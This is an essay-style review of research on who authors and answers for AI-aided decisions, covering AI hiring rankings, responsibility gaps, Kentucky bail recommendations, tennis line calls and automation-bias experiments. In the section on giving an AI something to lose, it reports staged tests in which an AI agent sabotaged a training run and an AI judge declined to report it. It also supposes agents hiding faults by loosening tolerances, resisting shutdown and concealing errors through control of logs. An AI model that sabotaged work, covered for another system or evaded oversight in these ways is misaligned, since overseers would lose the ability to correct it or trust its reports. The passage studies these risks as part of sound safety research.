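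Verification means checking an output against whatever it describes. Walton's recruiter "reviews" the ranking, which could mean anything from glancing at it to spending an afternoon with the applications. Even in a careful review, she can check that Amy has the degree she lists, but she cannot check whether Amy is likely to be a "high performer" without knowing what that phrase means. Walton adds that good systems weaken verification the most. A long run of sound shortlists is a reason to trust the next one, so people stop checking the systems with the best records and miss the cases those records don't cover.

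Acceptance turns a proposal into an action, as when a ranking becomes a set of rejection letters. The recruiter did something by deciding whom to advance, but how much she did depends on details that Walton leaves out. If 400 people applied and she read all twenty shortlisted applications before choosing six, she exercised judgment in rejecting the other fourteen on the shortlist, but not in rejecting the 380 who never reached it. At the extreme, some coding tools have a setting, which developers call "YOLO mode", that accepts every change the AI proposes.

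The last point is that someone must be willing to answer for the final form of the decision, including any harm they did not intend but could have foreseen. On paper, the recruiter does best here, since the firm can name her and she would defend the decision if questioned. Walton gives her little credit for this, arguing that when people are ready to defend a definition they never chose, it is a sign that they inherited it.

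Walton contrasts the recruiter with a physician who uses AI to draft consultation notes. The physician wants an accurate record, applies her profession's standards, corrects the draft against what happened in the room, and signs it. She did not invent those standards, just as the recruiter did not invent "high performer". But according to Walton, the physician's profession set its standards deliberately, and she adopted them by joining a practice that holds her to them. Nobody at the recruiter's firm ever adopted the definition of merit that came with the software.

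On this account, the firm could fix much of the problem with little effort. The head of hiring could ask the vendor what the label measures, consider whether managers' ratings are the right aim for this job, and approve or change it. The recruiter would then need to author only her part, by checking and accepting individual cases. Walton treats authorship as a matter of degree but also holds that a serious failure at any one point can defeat it. The paper does not specify how serious the failure has to be, so it leaves open how much of the decision belongs to a recruiter who reads twenty applications closely but never asks about the label.

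### Whether control is enough

Many philosophers think that "meaningful human control" is the way to prevent a responsibility gap. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, which Walton discusses, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who properly understands it. A defender of this theory could say that the hiring system already fails the first condition if the firm's records contain a biased idea of merit, because it is then not responding to the relevant moral reasons.

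Walton replies with a case in which the aim is sound. A system sorts customer-support tickets by how likely they are to escalate. Everyone agrees on what escalation means, and the operators understand the system. Yet an operator who works down the list may never have decided how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it. A person can also author a terrible decision, as when a commander knowingly deploys a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. These cases show that choosing an aim is different from having a good one. In the support case, though, a firm might not care whether anyone authored the order of the tickets, since the customers get the same service either way.

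A harder objection is that Walton asks too much. Recruiters had vague, inherited ideas of a good candidate long before software ranked anyone, and many of them probably never examined those ideas. Walton accepts that the failure is old, but argues that AI makes it easier to commit and harder to notice. That is plausible, though Walton does not measure it. Since the failure predates the software, removing the software would not by itself make anyone the author of the firm's hiring decisions.

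### The case that an author needs a stake

None of Walton's five points requires the author to risk anything. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) give a reason to think that something is missing. They start from psychological research suggesting that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues influence people's choices, and that people often make up their reasons afterwards. Some of these findings are disputed. But if responsibility required full knowledge and control of one's actions, few people would ever be responsible for anything.

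Vallor and Vierkant draw on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer to conclude that people hold each other responsible partly to make each other more responsible in future. The resentment of the person harmed and the shame of the person responsible drive this process, so it works only on someone whom other people's reactions can hurt. Such reactions cannot hurt machines, and they often do not reach the people who build and run them.

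Their main example is a clinician whose wrong diagnosis leaves a patient disabled. She may never learn why she missed the right one, but she is plainly the person who must answer for the error, and her reputation, income and professional standing are at risk. In a second version, the patient sends test results to an automated system, and a medical professional only checks samples of its diagnoses from time to time. If the system makes the same error, it is not obvious who must answer for it, since the checker has never met the patient and is one of a team that includes engineers and data scientists. In a third version, the checker also invented and built the system and is the only person who deploys it. The inventor may understand the error no better than the checker in the second version, but is clearly the person who must answer to the patient.

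Walton's recruiter is in much the same position as the checker. She never meets the applicants whom the system ranked low, and she never learns what they lost by being rejected. Vallor and Vierkant describe a similar case, an art contest whose judges see only the entries that an algorithm has selected.

Vallor and Vierkant's argument concerns how people become responsible and stay that way. It gives companies a good reason to keep recruiters where rejected applicants can reach them. But a clinician who has faced patients for thirty years could bring the same care to a case on the day before she retires, when she has little left to lose. The argument therefore supports exposure as a way to train judgment, but doesn't show that each authored decision requires it. Exposure can also be useless. In Vallor and Vierkant's example, stranded passengers' anger may upset an airline desk agent, who has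 almost no power to help them and learns nothing from it.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, an essay in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Susienka argues that when a life-changing decision is made about people, they deserve a human being who bears its moral weight, even if an AI would have reached the same correct result. A judge who sends someone to prison for life should appreciate what that means for this particular person and endorse the sentence as the judge's own. Susienka calls this "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. Susienka doubts that a signature and a power to override can provide this respect, because people under pressure to conform rarely override, and because the arrangement keeps the decider at a distance from the person affected.

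The weight Susienka has in mind is something like being troubled by what one is doing, not a penalty. Such distress might count as sharing the harm, but only people who already care will feel it, so an employer cannot impose it the way it can a fine. The argument also fits sentencing better than hiring. Susienka concentrates on roles that carry duties to a particular person, such as a doctor's duties to a patient, and wants public debate to decide which other decisions need a human. A recruiter with 400 applicants has a much weaker relationship with each of them, although an applicant who has been out of work for a year might see it differently.

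In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) focuses on deterrence. Suppose a physics simulation keeps failing, and someone could make it finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, which would hide a real fault. A scientist considering this knows it could damage their career. An AI agent has no career, and although people may retrain it or shut it down if they discover the shortcut, that does not threaten anything it was trying to protect when it acted. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system, not on the part that selected the action.

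In the hiring example, the ranking system has nothing at stake, so the firm relies on the recruiter to be cautious. DeBardeleben explains why the firm needs either a person with something to lose or a substitute, such as independent review, narrow permissions and reversible actions. This argument supports giving someone a personal stake only as one way to make systems safer, and is irrelevant to who authored the result.

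### Judgment without a stake

Being exposed to the consequences of a decision does not make someone its author. The recruiter could have lost her job all along, but the definition of "high performer" was still not hers. Walton argues that when nobody has authored a decision, the blame falls on the employee who is closest to it and easiest to replace. The firm dismisses her, gives the same system to her successor and appears to have held someone accountable. She is an unusual moral crumple zone because she had plenty of control and failed to use her judgment.

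Fear of blame can also discourage judgment. Suppose the firm blames a recruiter for every hire who fails, and three times as heavily if she departed from the ranking. Overriding the system then reduces the blame she can expect only if her own candidate is less than a third as likely to fail as the system's. If the system's choice has a 30% chance of failing, she will back her own candidate only when that candidate's chance is below 10%. She would still follow the ranking if her candidate had a 15% chance of failing, even though that candidate would be half as risky for the firm.

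Someone with nothing to lose can do everything that Walton asks. One of the two loan officers who refused the plumber was about to retire, but judged the aims, the standards and the case as carefully as the other. It would be odd to call this officer less of an author than the recruiter.

Legal systems protect judges from losses that might follow from an honest ruling. American federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour, Congress cannot cut their pay while they serve, and the losing side cannot sue them for damages over a ruling. These protections are meant to let judges rule against powerful or popular parties without fear. If authorship required a personal loss when a decision turned out badly, the best-protected judges would have the weakest claim to have authored their judgments, which seems plainly wrong. Susienka's own model of someone who bears moral weight is a judge, so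 even on that account a person can bear the weight of a decision without being exposed to its results.

Judges do face some exposure. They normally have to give reasons for important rulings, higher courts can reverse those rulings, and judges can lose their posts for serious misconduct. The example therefore counts against outcome exposure as a condition of authorship, but not against conduct exposure. It also suggests that authorship is more closely tied to answerability than to exposure. If a judge could give no reasons for a sentence, that would raise real doubt about whether the judge had decided anything, whereas having a secure salary raises no such doubt.

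Some philosophers challenge or deny the responsibility gap, and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists Tigard and Königs among them. According to Vallor and Vierkant, Tigard points out that people already hold someone to account when an agent that cannot be responsible acts unpredictably, such as a dog that bites, and can adapt the same practices to machines. Königs, in Walton's summary, argues that nobody has specified clearly when a gap would arise, and that its supposed harms are overstated. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, reduces it to older problems about many hands and collective agency. Walton can accept most of this. The firm, the vendor and the recruiter can all be blamed, but it may still be true that none of them judged what the firm should want in an employee.

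People's readiness to blame someone is a poor guide to whether that person authored the decision. The philosopher John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which the wish to blame somebody leads people to blame someone who does not deserve it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold humans responsible for harm that an AI system caused under those humans' supervision. This result can support those who deny the gap, but it fits Danaher's warning equally well, because the experiment shows whom people blame and not whether they are right to.

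Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps are worth having. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs somebody, and leaving the choice to a machine can spare people heavy guilt. Susienka would presumably reply that the person affected deserves a decider who carries that guilt. The disagreement is about whether the guilt does the affected person any good. That question matters less in hiring, where rejection disappoints most applicants without wronging them.

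### Accepting blame in advance

If exposure is useful but unfair when an employer imposes it, a natural solution is to ask for volunteers. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose this in reply to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. Before an army deploys such a weapon, someone of high rank would publicly sign a "blank check", accepting the blame and punishment for whatever it does, including acts that nobody could predict. The officer would take on this liability in exchange for the prestige of the post, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for the acts of the crew. If nobody volunteers, the army should not deploy the weapon.

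In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extend the proposal to all autonomous robots and describe it as putting one's skin in the game. They classify ways of assigning blame by who chooses the person to blame and when they choose.

| | The person volunteers | Others choose the person |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm | Blank check | Framing |
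| After the harm | Martyrdom | Scapegoating |

They argue that only the blank check is fair. A person whom others choose never agreed to take the blame, and punishing a volunteer who had no connection with the harm is unjust even if the volunteer wants it. Volunteering afterwards is also a poor deterrent, because the machine has already acted. Someone has to sign a blank check before the machine acts, so a cautious person can prevent the harm by refusing.

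Critics object that a promise cannot create guilt. Champagne and Tonkens quote Maximilian Kiener, who agrees that people can make themselves answerable by declaration but holds that genuine blame requires fault. They also quote Taddeo and Blanchard's complaint that the proposal assigns responsibility in name only. *A Moral Bind?* (2023) summarises a similar proposal by Taddeo and Blanchard themselves, which would allow autonomous weapons only if someone accepted responsibility beforehand for acts that nobody could have predicted or intended. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would never have run without the volunteer's agreement, so the volunteer is more than a bystander.

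That reply makes the volunteer an author of the decision to switch the robot on, but not of what the robot then does, and Champagne and Tonkens do not claim otherwise. In their earlier paper, they explicitly deny that a person must have causally authored an act to take moral responsibility for it.

The hiring system is far less autonomous than the robots they have in mind, but the same distinction applies. Suppose the recruiter, without asking what "high performer" means, signs a form agreeing that the firm may dismiss her if the shortlists turn out to discriminate. She now has more to lose, but she has authored no more of the decision than before. The firm could even pay someone well to sign such forms all day, and that person would accept a great deal of exposure without making any hiring decisions.

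The form might still indirectly lead a recruiter to author the decision. A careful recruiter would ask what the system predicts before she agreed to answer for it, and might refuse to sign until the firm changed it. But she would have to suspect a problem, and a recruiter who trusted the system would sign willingly, like the bank chiefs who kept their shares in 2008. She would also need to be free to refuse. Champagne and Tonkens require informed and unforced consent, and hold that responsibility arguably passes to anyone who forces another person to sign. A general can perhaps decline to deploy a weapon, but a junior recruiter who declines to use the firm's software may lose her job. The form would therefore suit the executive who bought the system better than the employee who operates it.

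### Giving an AI something to lose

Another possibility is to give the machine itself a stake, which DeBardeleben finds it lacks. People have punished things that were not responsible agents before. Champagne and Tonkens recall that in 1386 the French town of Falaise dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. They regard punishing unfeeling robots as the same kind of pretence, which may satisfy the crowd while the owner goes unpunished.

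A future AI might not be so indifferent. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* observes that some writers on the responsibility gap ask whether an AI can deserve punishment, while others ask whether it can explain and justify its conduct. Deterrence requires less than either, only a system that prefers some futures to others and adjusts its actions to avoid a penalty. DeBardeleben accepts that an AI could develop a lasting interest in its own operation or reputation, but says that most systems in use today have no durable preferences about themselves. A language model often retains nothing from earlier calls unless developers add memory. Such a system may predict the consequences of an action very well but have no future of its own to protect.

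DeBardeleben also doubts that giving AI such an interest would make it safer. A system that wanted to keep running might resist shutdown, and one that wanted to keep its authority might conceal its defects. A penalty would deter such a system only if people could impose it reliably and without giving the system new reasons to escape their control. This is a serious difficulty because punishment gives a reason to hide errors as well as to avoid them. People who fear punishment also hide mistakes, but an AI agent that controls the relevant logs may be able to hide them more thoroughly.

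Using a second AI as the inspector might not solve the problem. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which an AI research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. These were staged tests, and the agent acted because it objected to the work, not because it feared a penalty. But they show that an inspector with the same dispositions as the system it inspects can fail in the same way. DeBardeleben would instead have one process propose an action and another, with different information and goals, approve it.

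Even an effective penalty would not answer Walton's question. Walton allows that a sufficiently capable future system might author a decision, but only if it judged what the decision should aim for and answered for those aims. A ranking system that wanted to avoid deletion would have reason to produce shortlists that drew no complaints, and it could do so without considering what the firm should want in an employee.

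## Kentucky bail judges and the cost of a mistake

Judges with secure posts and salaries can still lose their reputations, and in bail decisions almost all of that risk comes from being too lenient. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused person can go home until trial or must first post money as bail. Anyone who cannot raise the money stays in jail without having been convicted. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

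If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public and has the judge's name on it, but the mistake of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble and come back for trial stays hidden. A bail judge therefore has some skin in the game when a mistake harms a released defendant's victims, and almost none when it harms the defendant.

### Adding a recommendation to a risk score

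*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a change in Kentucky law that may have reduced this exposure. Court officers already scored each defendant with a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a past felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The score predicted "pretrial misconduct", meaning missing a court date or getting arrested again before trial. Within 24 hours after the defendant arrived at the jail, an officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided on bail in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

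In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and its recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants scored as low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. To match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. It could have used either cut-off with the same risk scores, so the choice was a policy judgment about how much risk to accept.

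### Two ways to measure the effect

Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Her first method uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group. If judges had become more lenient that summer for some other reason, such as crowded jails, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but they did not. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of roughly 50%.

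Her second method compares defendants on either side of the cut-off, since someone with 13 points is nearly the same risk as someone with 14. After the law changed, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. Part of this gap had other causes. The officer described defendants with 13 points as "moderate" and those with 14 as "high", and defendants with 14 points were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law changed, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% rate at which judges were lenient to defendants with 14 points.

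Both results are complicated by the law's other change, which made it compulsory to discuss the risk level on the call. This had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a prediction they had not heard before. To estimate how often this happened, Albright compared defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, who got the same recommendation. The gap in leniency between them was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges react to the risk level in the same way whenever they hear it, they must already have been using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9), so the law introduced it in the remaining fifth. At the higher cut-off, hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could have increased leniency by at most 8.1 points, and a fifth of that is 1.6. The effect of the recommendation alone is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase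 of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

That range corrects the 40% from the second method. The 50% covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants, so Albright checked it separately on defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and afterwards the rate rose by 14 to 15 percentage points. Judges could see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, so they can have learned very little from the risk level, and the recommendation probably accounts for most of the rise.

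### Why judges became more lenient

Albright argues that if a recommendation only gave judges information about risk, it should have changed almost nothing, because most judges already knew the risk level. She concludes that it made mistakes less harmful to the judge. A judge who follows the legislature's advice and turns out to be wrong can share the blame with the legislature.

A simplified version of her model shows how this would work. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will commit misconduct if released. Let *m* be how bad a visible mistake is for the judge personally, and *d* how bad it is for the judge to detain someone. The judge detains when *p* × *m* is greater than *d*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *d*/*m*. If *m* is 4 and *d* is 1, the judge detains anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 25%. If the recommendation cuts *m* to 2.5, the threshold rises to 40%.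 The judge now releases a defendant with a 30% chance of misconduct, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

Suppose the judge sees 300 defendants. A hundred have a 10% chance of misconduct, a hundred have a 30% chance and a hundred a 50% chance. The table also includes a judge under unusual public pressure, for whom a visible mistake carries a penalty of 12.

| Judge's cost of a visible mistake | Detains above | Released defendants who commit misconduct | Detained defendants who would not have |
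|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | 0 | 210 |
| 4 | 25% | 10 | 120 |
| 2.5 | 40% | 40 | 50 |

The judge is equally good at predicting misconduct in all three rows, so more exposure only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is for the public, which may have little to do with how bad it is for the judge. Albright measured bail decisions but not later misconduct, so her results do not show whether Kentucky was better off.

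Albright's full model also allows for defendants who can pay. She assumes that nobody blames the judge if a defendant pays bail and then commits a crime, because demanding money looks wise in hindsight. If half of defendants can pay, demanding money leads to detention only half the time, and the judge's threshold for demanding it falls from 25% to 12.5%. Money bail protects the judge from blame whether or not the defendant can afford it, but it protects the public only if the defendant can't afford it or is deterred from crime by the prospect of losing the money.

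The evidence that blame was the reason is indirect. Albright could not listen to the calls behind these decisions and had no measure of how much blame judges expected, so she offers anecdotes. Judges in New York City reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed, partly because it did not match his risk assessment.

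Other explanations also fit the numbers. Judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. They may also have learned something about risk, since "moderate" does not state a probability, and a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants suggests that these defendants are not very dangerous. The result for people with a score of zero makes the last explanation less likely but does not affect the other two. In the abstract of a later version, Albright no longer mentions liability and says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include the small effort of explaining oneself. Her study is strong evidence that advice can change a judge's decisions without changing the judge's prediction, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason.

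Her explanation also bears on authorship. The legislature set the standard for release, but a judge who considered a defendant and agreed that the standard suited the case would still have authored the decision to accept it. If the judge released the same defendant mainly because someone else would take the blame, it is less clear that anyone judged the individual case.

### Bail decisions before an election

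If judges are more lenient when they are less exposed, they should become harsher as an election approaches. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. The study concludes that public scrutiny of this kind does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

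The return to normal suggests that the campaign temporarily made a visible mistake more damaging to judges, as in the first row of the table. If it had made them more careful, or taught them to trust the algorithm, at least some of the effect should have lasted. Following the advice also gives a judge some protection, because a judge who ignores a recommendation to detain has no one to share the blame with if the defendant commits a crime.

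The finding about misconduct is less certain than it sounds. According to Angelova and colleagues' online appendix, the data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, only 17 of whom were up for reelection, and the algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases. If judges detained an extra 10% of that fifth before the election (2% of all defendants), and a third of those people would otherwise have committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, which a study of this size could easily miss. The extra detentions may have prevented some crime, but probably not much.

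The appendix also shows that judges regularly accepted a risk of blame that they could have avoided. Over the whole period, they released about two-thirds of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Fear of blame seems to affect some of their decisions without determining most of them.

### Judges who override the algorithm

Whether it matters that exposed judges defer to an algorithm depends on how good their own judgment is. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm that advised them. A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. For each judge, they therefore estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which defendants to release, at the same release rate.

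Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges released many people whom the strict ones would have detained. Angelova and colleagues used the behaviour of those people to estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm had similar politics and experience to the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether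 a defendant could afford bail, none of which the algorithm considered. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

For most of these judges, deferring to the algorithm would have improved accuracy, even if they did it only to avoid blame. But before elections, judges followed the advice to detain more often, which changed how many people they jailed as well as whom. The algorithm's advantage at a fixed release rate does not justify this change. Pressure to follow the algorithm would also discourage the one judge in ten whose overrides are worth having. To improve decisions, a court would have to identify those judges, and a judge's exposure to public anger does not help it do so.

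The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points by the second work period afterwards. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright suggests that it could also reflect fear of blame, since a shocking crime makes the public less forgiving of the next lenient decision.

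### Tennis umpires and defensive decision-making

Defensive decision-making means choosing the option that is easier to defend afterwards over the one that seems better for the people affected. It is hard to prove that judges do this, because researchers can directly observe only one of the two kinds of mistake. In tennis, researchers can observe both kinds. From 2006, professional players could challenge a line call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed the crowd where the ball had landed, and the call was overturned if it was wrong. Hawk-Eye had already recorded landing points at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, so researchers could compare umpires' first calls with and without the threat of public correction.

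*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' calls in 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from before challenges began. Before challenges, umpires wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. That share rose by 8.6 percentage points after challenges began, while the share of balls up to 20 mm inside the line that they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. For all balls within 100 mm of the line, umpires made slightly fewer mistakes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

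Umpires would lean towards calling close balls in because having a wrong "out" call corrected is more embarrassing. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, correcting the call settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play. When Hawk-Eye overturns it, the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, based on whether the other player could have returned the ball. The players may dispute that ruling too, in front of the crowd.

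Umpires moved towards wrongly calling balls in, even though Hawk-Eye was more likely to expose that mistake. Within 100 mm of the line, players' challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. Umpires seem to have minded the trouble that followed an overturned "out" call more than correction itself. Within a match, they called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye had overturned an "out" call, and fewer after it had overturned an "in" call. The increase was larger than the decrease by about 9 percentage points per reversal.

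Umpires may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling "out" too readily, since they called "in" on 43% of balls within 20 mm of the line before challenges and 49% afterwards. But learning should have reduced mistakes, and the error rate on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line rose by about 7 percentage points. The comparison is also weakened because tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When Almog and colleagues considered only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also cite research on baseball's 2026 challenge system for balls and strikes, which found that umpires' decisions shifted when challenges came mostly from one side.

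An organisation that counts only total mistakes could miss a shift from one kind to the other. Wrong "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3 per hundred balls within 100 mm of the line, while wrong "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2. That is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally bad. Bail decisions involve a similar trade-off with much higher stakes, since one kind of mistake keeps people in jail.

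A court could make judges' exposure more even by making needless detention visible. Where it assigns cases at random, it can estimate how many people a judge jailed needlessly by comparing judges, much as Angelova and colleagues did, though it cannot identify those people. It could also hold judges accountable for how they decide by requiring reasons for detention as well as release. Laboratory experiments can test whether having to give reasons makes people more careful. Kentucky's law took a small step in this direction by requiring judges who demanded money against the recommendation to say why, but an answer as short as "flight risk" would not show that the judge had thought about the defendant.

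## Experiments on people who must answer for machine-aided decisions

Researchers who study judges seldom know which decisions were mistakes. In a laboratory, experimenters can plant errors in a machine's output and count how many people catch them. They can also choose at random who will have to answer for the work, so any difference between the groups is probably due to accountability. Psychologists began running such experiments with flight simulators in the 1990s.

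They distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The bank's clerk makes a commission error by approving the refusal of the plumber without opening the file.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

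In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often such errors happen. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

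Skitka had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. They guessed that the aid was about 81% reliable at announcing events, when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, so taking it away would have made their performance worse.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias by telling students which part of their performance they would have to answer for. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Having to answer for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not help in the same way. That makes sense, because obeying the aid is the quickest way to respond to its instructions.

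Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested professional pilots trained on computerised cockpits. Telling the pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar pattern in two groups of people in a simulated cockpit.

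The finding about felt accountability is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign that feeling at random. Suppose ten of twenty pilots are careful by temperament, and that careful pilots feel accountable and check their instruments whatever anyone tells them. Random assignment would put about five of them in each group, so the instruction would appear to have no effect. But comparing the ten who feel accountable with the ten who don't would show a large difference, even though persuading the other ten that they were accountable might not make them check anything. The influence could also run the other way, if pilots describe themselves as accountable because they have checked everything. The researchers also made this comparison after the fact, which makes a chance result more likely.

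Perhaps the instruction failed because most pilots already felt accountable. Their licences depend on how they fly, and in a real aircraft so do their lives. Students may have had more room to change because they did not already feel accountable in this way. But some of the pilots evidently did not feel accountable either, and employers would most want such an instruction to work on them.

### Responsibility and suspicion

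Accountability did help in a later experiment where the machine was often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. The study was small, with about thirteen students for each combination of reliability and accountability if each student worked under only one.

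In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a task much like that of Walton's recruiter. Their 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, imagined they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, they picked five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated the applicants' suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and it underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's own pages.

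The researchers gave each participant one of three sets of instructions. A control group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

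The third group felt more responsible, but there was no sign that they checked more. In the first task, they opened an average of 10.5 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that read about errors opened 15.2, significantly more than the control group, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. None of the instructions led people to choose significantly better applicants, but the control group already picked more than four of the five best on average, which left little room for improvement.

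The study was too small to rule out an effect of responsibility on checking. The responsible group differed from the control group by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and an experiment with about thirty people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The study gives stronger evidence that a warning about errors works than that a statement of responsibility doesn't work.

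A calculation suggests why the warning may have worked better. Suppose that checking an output takes effort *e*, that a person loses *L* if they miss an error, and that they believe the chance of an error is *r*. If checking always reveals the error, it is worth the effort when *r* × *L* is greater than *e*. Someone who thinks the machine is wrong once in a hundred outputs will therefore check only if *L* is more than a hundred times *e*, while someone who thinks it is wrong once in ten will check if *L* is more than ten times *e*. Raising *r* from 1% to 10% with a warning has the same effect as making the penalty ten times larger. If a person is sure that the machine is right, *r* is zero and no penalty will make them check.

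The statement of responsibility may have raised *L* a little, but it probably did not change *r*. When Kupfer and colleagues asked whether people had checked the ratings because errors might occur, the responsible group agreed no more strongly than the control group. Skitka's students, by contrast, thought the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time but had little to lose by following it. In Shah and Bliss's experiment, the worse aid was wrong so often that students almost certainly noticed, and making them accountable gave them a reason to act on it. The studies differ in many other ways, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varies both *r* and *L*.

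Telling overseers that they are responsible may help least with the machines that seem most reliable. A bank clerk who has seen a machine issue a thousand sensible refusals has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### A bonus for accuracy

Money is the most direct way to give people a stake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, included a test of this. The researchers recruited people in the United States through an online work platform and paid them £1.95 each. Participants saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, which an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

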